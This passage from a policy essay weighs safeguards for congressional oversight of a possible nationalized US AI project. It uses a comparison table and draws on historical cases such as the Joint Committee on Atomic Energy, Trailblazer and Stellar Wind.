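| Safeguard | Failure it addresses | Evidence for it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dedicated committee | Several committees each know part of a program | The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy learned what other members could not | Members may become promoters |
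| Cleared technical staff | Members cannot test officials' claims | Diane Roark saw early that Trailblazer lacked a workable design | Nobody has to act on an aide's advice |
| Special inspector general | Managers control what overseers hear | The Pentagon's inspector general largely confirmed the complaint about Trailblazer | Findings may stay secret for years |
| Board that must approve major steps | Objections come too late | Justice Department officials changed Stellar Wind after refusing to certify it | The president would probably choose its members |
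| Public rules | Officials rely on a secret reading of the law | Norway's overseers could compare stored data with a published statute | Rules do not reveal a hidden program |
| Dated declassification | Voters cannot judge the overseers | Opened archives show who knew about the atomic bomb | Disclosure may come too late |

The case for public rules is the strongest. Congress can debate and write them without seeing anything classified, and they give every other overseer a standard to check the program against. A law could say whether the program may analyze Americans' communications, who may use its models before an election, and which decisions need a court's approval. It could also require the executive to publish its interpretation of those rules, as Pozen proposes.

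A dedicated committee would probably get good information, but the atomic energy committee had excellent information and was still slow to question reactor safety. Congress could reduce this risk by reserving seats for members of the judiciary committees, who have less reason to want the program to grow. It could also assign responsibility for safety and for promotion to different committees. The armed services, intelligence and appropriations committees would lose power to a new committee, so they would probably resist it, as appropriators did after the September 11 attacks.

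The committee's staff would need regular contact with the people building the models. Harris and Harris want the project's overseers to talk to its researchers "directly and constantly", instead of getting everything through managers. This fits the evidence from Norway and the Netherlands, where inspectors search the agencies' systems themselves. Roark's experience with Trailblazer suggests expert staff also need committee members willing to use their findings.

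An inspector general could help if the law guaranteed access from the first day. The NSA's inspector general learned of Stellar Wind ten months after it began. Hastings-Woodhouse doubts that ordinary inspectors general or Congress's auditors have the technical knowledge to judge how an AI project manages its risks. The paper suggests a special office like the ones Congress created for the reconstruction of Afghanistan and the 2008 bank rescue.

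Such an office would also depend on employees willing to report problems. Current law protects contractors who report "a substantial and specific danger" to the public, but a researcher may have good reason to fear a model without being able to say exactly what it will do. Hastings-Woodhouse favors protecting anyone who reasonably believes that speaking up would make a catastrophe less likely. The complaint about Tulsi Gabbard, which took almost eight months to reach congressional leaders, suggests that the law also needs deadlines.

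The deadline for declassifying records would have to reflect how quickly AI models are replaced. Officials may keep many records secret for 25 years, but Schneier and Sanders point out that new models replace the best ones within months. The project could perhaps publish a model's test results and the board's votes on it two or three years after replacing it. Officials would object that the newer model might share the old one's weaknesses, and they would sometimes be right. Congress could let them withhold passages that describe those weaknesses, as long as someone outside the project reviewed each decision.

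Congress might not keep control of the money. A project that needed huge sums every year would have to keep satisfying legislators, but reconciliation can provide several years' money at once. The administration has used that procedure for Golden Dome and has already asked to use it for government-owned AI infrastructure. A nationalized laboratory could also earn money by selling access to its models. If Congress let it keep those earnings, it might eventually need little from appropriators, and a committee that disliked its work would need Congress to pass a new law to stop it.

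Aschenbrenner expects the leading AI laboratories to combine into a single national effort. Congress would have the most influence before that happened. It can now compare what OpenAI says is possible or safe with what Anthropic and Google say, and each company has a reason to point out its rivals' mistakes. After a merger, the program's managers would have no American competitor with the knowledge to contradict them.
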